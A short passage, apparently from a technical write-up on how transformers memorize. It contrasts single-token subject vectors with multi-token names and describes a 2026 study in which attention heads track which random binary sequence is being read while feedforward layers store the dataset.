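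A general selector that reads single-token vectors should be affected much less, because each new subject would get a new vector. This doesn't work for biographies, where people's names span several tokens. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) provides an even greater contrast, with transformers that memorize random binary sequences. Their attention heads pass on which sequence the model is reading, and their feedforward layers store the particular dataset. With only two symbols, the token vectors can't store thousands of sequences, so the feedforward layers have to.
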